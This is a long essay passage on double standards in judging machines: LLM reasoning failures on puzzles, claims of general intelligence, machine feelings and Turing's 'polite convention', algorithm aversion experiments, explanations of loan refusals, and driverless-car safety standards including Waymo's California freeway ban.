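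Yet a constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about 73% of the time, but its performance there was nearly perfect. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

Lawsen's strongest criticism concerned another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original paper counted models as failing when they didn't find one. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases, but noted that models already failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

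Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back repeatedly without breaking the rule. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, versions which have far fewer solutions.

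Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of the models' answers. But by his own corrected figures, the models had room to list the moves for at least 12 disks, so the limit can't explain failures at eight. He suggested the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still had trouble at about eight disks.

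Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, and in a small trial they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The two tasks test different abilities. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, though it may have memorized such a well-known one, while listing the moves shows whether it can carry out a long routine without mistakes.

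Neither the Apple paper nor these two replies report human scores on the puzzles, so the results can't show that the models fall below a human standard. If a person had to dictate 1,023 moves with no pegs in front of her, and one mistake counted as failure, I suspect few people would conclude from her failure that she could not reason.

Later results suggest that the weakness was in reliability. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports scores on ten disks of 8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 16% for the newer Sonnet 4.5. Neither is a current model. A solver with independent errors would score 16% if it got about 99.8% of its moves right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps, roughly what twenty disks require, without a mistake. Banks get dependable work from fallible clerks in a similar way, by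 organizing the work so that one slip doesn't ruin it.

### Demands that few people meet

In 2026 *Nature* published a Comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They reject demands such as perfection and mastery of every field because individual people don't meet them either, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. When critics point out that models make things up, Chen and his co-authors reply that people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent.

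They sorted the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

Their treatment of the body is a weak point. They call requiring a body anthropocentric, but as Daniel Story pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their own definition is anthropocentric, and some of what humans can do involves controlling a body.

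A more serious reply is that a human test may not measure in a machine what it measures in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Psychologists often model the answer to a test question *i* as

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

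Here *ξ* is the hidden trait, such as extraversion, *λᵢ* is how strongly the question reflects it, *αᵢ* is a baseline, and *εᵢ* is noise. The test has "measurement invariance" across two groups if members with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without it, the same score can indicate different levels of the trait in different groups.

Personality tests show how this can go wrong. Agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item scores 4 on the first and, because the scale is reversed, 2 on the second. Its average of 3 looks human, since average human scores across traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample, but the model would have given the same answers to any questions.

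This objection doesn't support marking machines more strictly. If a human intelligence test doesn't measure intelligence in a machine, a low score is no better evidence than a high one. The objection also matters less when the result is valuable in itself, as with a mathematical proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on who found it.

Chen and his co-authors also say that people judge one another's understanding by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) calls this symmetry "fictitious". Engineers know that language models work by predicting text, and Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept machine intelligence only if the known mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour. That test is too strict, because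 people would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better case on Daily Nous, arguing that knowing an answer came from a human is relevant evidence and that using it isn't bias. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but she should be more careful if she knows that someone has been making convincing fakes. Maudlin's example of a fake mind is an enormous table that lists a reply to every possible input, which could pass a typed test without being intelligent. If he is right, hiding whether an answer came from a human or a machine removes relevant evidence as well as prejudice.

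Millière and Rathkopf would also look inside the machine, but to see whether it has learnt a general method that works on new cases, even if people use a different one. A machine would pass this test with an unfamiliar but general way of adding, but not with a table of memorized sums. That seems a fairer use of the evidence than requiring a machine to work as people do.

### The polite convention

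The process that produces a machine's behaviour matters even more when the question is whether the machine feels anything. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied in 1950 that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that another person thinks. People usually avoid arguing about this endlessly, he wrote, by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

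The argument for extending the convention to machines is that fair play requires it. If people credit one another with minds because of how they behave, a machine that behaves the same way should get the same courtesy. Turing imagined an oral exam for a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

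Turing thought that answers like these would impress Jefferson. They would be good evidence that the machine understood the poem, but Jefferson had also asked whether it felt anything. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, and said only that people did not need to solve it before deciding how well a machine could play the imitation game.

The convention among people also rests on more than behaviour. Each person knows from her own experience what pain is like, and knows that other people have similar bodies and brains. Babies cry when hurt, long before anyone could have taught them to describe pain. Little of this other evidence applies to a machine that talks like a person.

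Even what a language model says about its feelings is weaker evidence than it seems. People often write about pain, joy and loneliness, so a system that learns to imitate human writing will learn to produce the signs of feeling, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. Developers can make it worse through later training, which, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, encourages reassuring replies in the first person.

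A complaint of pain is weaker evidence that an AI system can feel if systems without feelings would often complain too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can feel, and it then complains of pain. If 90% of systems with feelings would complain, but only 1% of those without, her estimate should rise to about 91%. If 80% of those without feelings would also complain, because they learnt from human text, her estimate should rise only to about 11%.

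Believing a person's complaint while doubting the same words from a machine is a double standard, but this difference in the evidence justifies it. People similarly doubt one another in some settings. A theatre audience doesn't call an ambulance when an actor groans, because he would groan whether or not he was hurt.

The gaming problem doesn't show that machines feel nothing. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them, so its denials are weak evidence too. Facts about how a model works are harder to fake. *Six misconceptions* argues that current models lack a body, continuous learning and the kind of stable internal state that would support human-like experience. But people know mainly from their own case that these features go with experience, and a machine might have experiences of a less human kind without them.

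This uncertainty matters for moral status, meaning whether a machine's interests count for their own sake. Extending a polite convention to machines takes little effort, but legal protection could restrict what owners do with them, and withholding it could allow real suffering if the machines do feel. Anyone who says that hurting a robot would wrong the robot itself needs some evidence that it can be hurt. Estrada would protect delivery robots from bullying because of the work they do, so his argument doesn't need that evidence.

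## Errors, explanations and accidents

Turing guessed in a 1947 lecture that people would allow a blundering machine "no mercy", but he had no evidence for it. Psychologists tested the idea decades later, starting from other sources. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports an influential set of experiments and does not cite Turing. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea that people distrust algorithms to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl.

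### Seeing an algorithm err

In the first of Dietvorst's five studies, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' files and predicted how each applicant had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and the rest did neither. After each practice prediction they saw the right answer. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

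Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own predictions. Yet people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Three more studies had the same result. In one, the alternative was another person's predictions. In the other two, the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, and people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

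Confidence followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale in the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had watched it make predictions. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with practice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had not practiced expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Practice roughly halved both expectations, so by this measure people judged themselves about as harshly as they judged the model.

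"No mercy" is also too strong. Among people in that study who expected the model to get more ranks exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform and make mistakes still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may be why they treated the two differently. That could justify staying with a human forecaster for years, but it was a poor reason to prefer one in these experiments, because nobody received feedback during the ten paid predictions.

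### When people prefer the machine

Logg and her co-authors found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The experimenters measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

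weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it came from the algorithm, and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm, but only to 149 after the same advice from people. The results were similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs or guessed whether two strangers would like each other. When 119 researchers predicted the result of the dating experiment, on average they expected people to favour human advice.

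This is also a double standard, but in the machine's favour. It conflicts with the earlier experiments less than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no mistakes, chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and nobody in the weight experiment saw it fail. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

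Reviews that pool many experiments find that people are not uniformly averse to AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not need a personal touch, as in forecasting a product's sales. They tend to avoid it when they think it is less competent. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be less favourable than a random response to a person about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that this aversion changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

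These averages cover all kinds of attitudes to AI, while Turing's guess was about what happens after a mistake. The evidence on that narrower point is more favourable to him. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, reports that people often expect algorithms to perform almost perfectly, and then lose trust in them faster after an error, even a minor one.

Studies of this kind need a human adviser for comparison. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point both rejected correct advice from a decision aid about 45% of the time, and did so more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure alone doesn't show a double standard, because people also underrate good advice from other people. In earlier experiments that Logg and her co-authors cite, people moved only 30–35% of the way towards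 another person's advice, although moving halfway would generally have been more accurate.

Most of these experiments also used advice in a fixed form, such as a single number. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a long conversation with a chatbot could give people more evidence of its competence, but also give the chatbot more chances to persuade them.

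### A refused loan

If a bank's loan officer rejected a man's application, she might tell him that his debts were too high for his income, and most people would accept that explanation. If a neural network rejected it, critics might want to know how millions of internal numbers combined to produce the decision.

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this demand is too strict. They review evidence that people's decisions are often far from transparent. The officer may sincerely blame the debts when the man's accent actually put her off, and nobody can look inside her head to check. They propose that algorithms' decisions should be explained the way people explain decisions to one another, by giving reasons rather than describing the machinery. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if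 he had owed £8,000 instead of £12,000. This applies fair play to explanations, although the argument doesn't depend on anything Turing wrote.

Some US states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the process, while judges, recruiters and doctors need not explain every decision (Young 2022). Young describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues, who think people accept this difference because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

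In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill summarizes the case for equal treatment as the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects this inference because two deciders can be equally opaque in different ways, and the difference may matter. A bank knows roughly how loan officers go wrong, because it has long experience of tired and prejudiced people. But a network might refuse an applicant because of the hour he filled in the form, which nobody would think to check.

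Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. The loan example shows why that might be so. Suppose the bank has 100 officers who each handle 1,000 applications a year, and one of them wrongly refuses 5% of hers because of the applicants' postcodes. She harms 50 people, some of whom may do better with a colleague. If the network has learnt the same rule and handles every application, it wrongly refuses 5,000 people, and applying at another branch won't help them.

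People can repeat an error as widely as a machine can, though. If all 100 officers shared the prejudice, they would also wrongly refuse 5,000 people. The stronger reason for inspecting the network more closely is that the inspection would achieve more. The bank can submit the same application to the network a thousand times, changing only the postcode, whereas an officer would quickly notice the repetition. If the test finds a fault, the bank can correct it at every branch with one repair, but it has no comparable way to correct the prejudice of 100 officers.

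This supports a stricter standard for what the bank's auditors should be able to find out, but it gives the applicant little reason to want a description of the network. He needs to know what he could change and whether he has grounds for appeal, and an ordinary reason is enough for that if it is true. The machine has an advantage here because the bank can check the claim about £8,000 by running the application again.

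Unclear responsibility may also justify holding the network to a higher standard. An officer who gives a bad reason can be held responsible for it, but when a network refuses someone, the bank may blame the supplier and the supplier may blame the data. The simplest remedy is to hold the bank responsible for every refusal, whether an officer or a network made it. A strict demand for explanations can also harm applicants, if the bank goes back to human officers because nobody can explain the network and the officers wrongly refuse more people.

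### How safe a driverless car has to be

Estrada allowed for stricter safety standards for driverless cars in his discussion of Turing's fair play. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, approached the question through research on algorithm aversion and measured the difference in standards in three surveys with 4,566 respondents.

The first survey asked respondents how safe a hired car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record the company had published. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. Respondents' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

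People were strict about human drivers too, so much of this strictness is not a double standard. On average, people in the third survey wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%, and the double standard is the 11-point gap. Telling people that most drivers overrate themselves lowered their opinion of their own driving and the level of safety they required of a human driver, but made no clear difference to what they required of a self-driving car. All these answers were about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues accept that people may behave differently when they can take real ones.

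One possible cause of the gap is that people especially dislike harm from something meant to protect them. In an older experiment that Shariff and his co-authors describe, people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although it was more likely to fail them. They may react the same way when a driverless car promoted as safe kills someone.

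That reaction could lead to many avoidable deaths. Shariff and his co-authors cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is partly because engineers could use the early cars' experience to improve later ones. But the cars can save those lives only if people ride in them, and a series of early accidents might put people off for years.

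British law sets a standard between the average driver and perfection. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the government's page on *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already holds people to this standard, so in one sense the Act is a clear case of fair play. But many human drivers are tired, distracted or drunk, so a car that only matched the average crash rate would probably fall short. The car has to meet the standard the law sets for people, which is higher than the one people achieve. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, whereas learner drivers don't have to show that they will make the roads safer.

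The principles are not yet in force. The government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June 2026. The ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, lists the draft's five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to the road. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government expected to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Until Parliament approves a final version, Britain has no settled way of testing cars against the standard set in law.

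### What an average crash rate leaves out

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles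 in San Francisco* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction. Another had tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

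The 82% figure can be accurate and the ban still justified. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a construction zone, and driverless cars cause 18 over the same distance, five of them in construction zones. The driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes overall but five times as many in construction zones. An average can also miss dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua that the average describes past performance, which may differ from current performance because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles.

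The regulators' main complaint was repetition. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that similar incidents had led to restrictions and corrections in May, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Turing's leniency did not extend to a machine that repeats one kind of error and cannot be corrected. A person who kept driving into closed roads after a warning might lose her licence, while everyone else would keep theirs. But Waymo's cars share a design, so a fault in one is likely to be in many, and it makes some sense to treat the fleet as a single driver.

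But Waymo's fleet has driven 270 million miles, as far as at least 270 people drive in their lifetimes, even if each drives a million miles. A group of 270 good drivers would make some alarming mistakes over their lifetimes. A fair comparison would require knowing how often human drivers enter construction zones per mile of freeway driving. A regulator can learn little about Waymo's rate from three cars at one closure.

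Another argument for strictness is that driverless cars endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians and road workers, but human drivers do too. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, so on those figures most people who did not choose the risk are better off with its cars. The argument is stronger when driverless cars shift risk from one group to another. In the made-up example above, road workers would be right to object to the cars, even though everyone else would be safer.

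It can also be harder to say who is at fault. Waymo's remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so a bad decision may come from the software, a remote worker or the company's procedures. This is a reason to require good records and to name a company that must answer for the car, as with the bank's network, but not to require fewer crashes.

The strongest reason for expecting more of the machine is that engineers can redesign it. Waymo can change how its whole fleet treats traffic cones, and no one can do the same for all human drivers. Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. A standard that rises as the technology improves would make use of engineers' ability to redesign the cars. Demanding the final level of safety at the start would keep cars off the road that were already safer than the people driving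 in their place.

Any judgment of a ban must also count the injuries that the cars would have prevented. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes applied equally on every road, its cars would have avoided 82 of every 100 such crashes by human drivers. But nobody can use that figure to estimate the effect on California's freeways, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in the state only in November 2025, and the overall average doesn't separate freeways from city streets. If its cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, despite their trouble with construction zones, some passengers will be injured riding with human drivers because of the ban, when they would have been safe in a Waymo.
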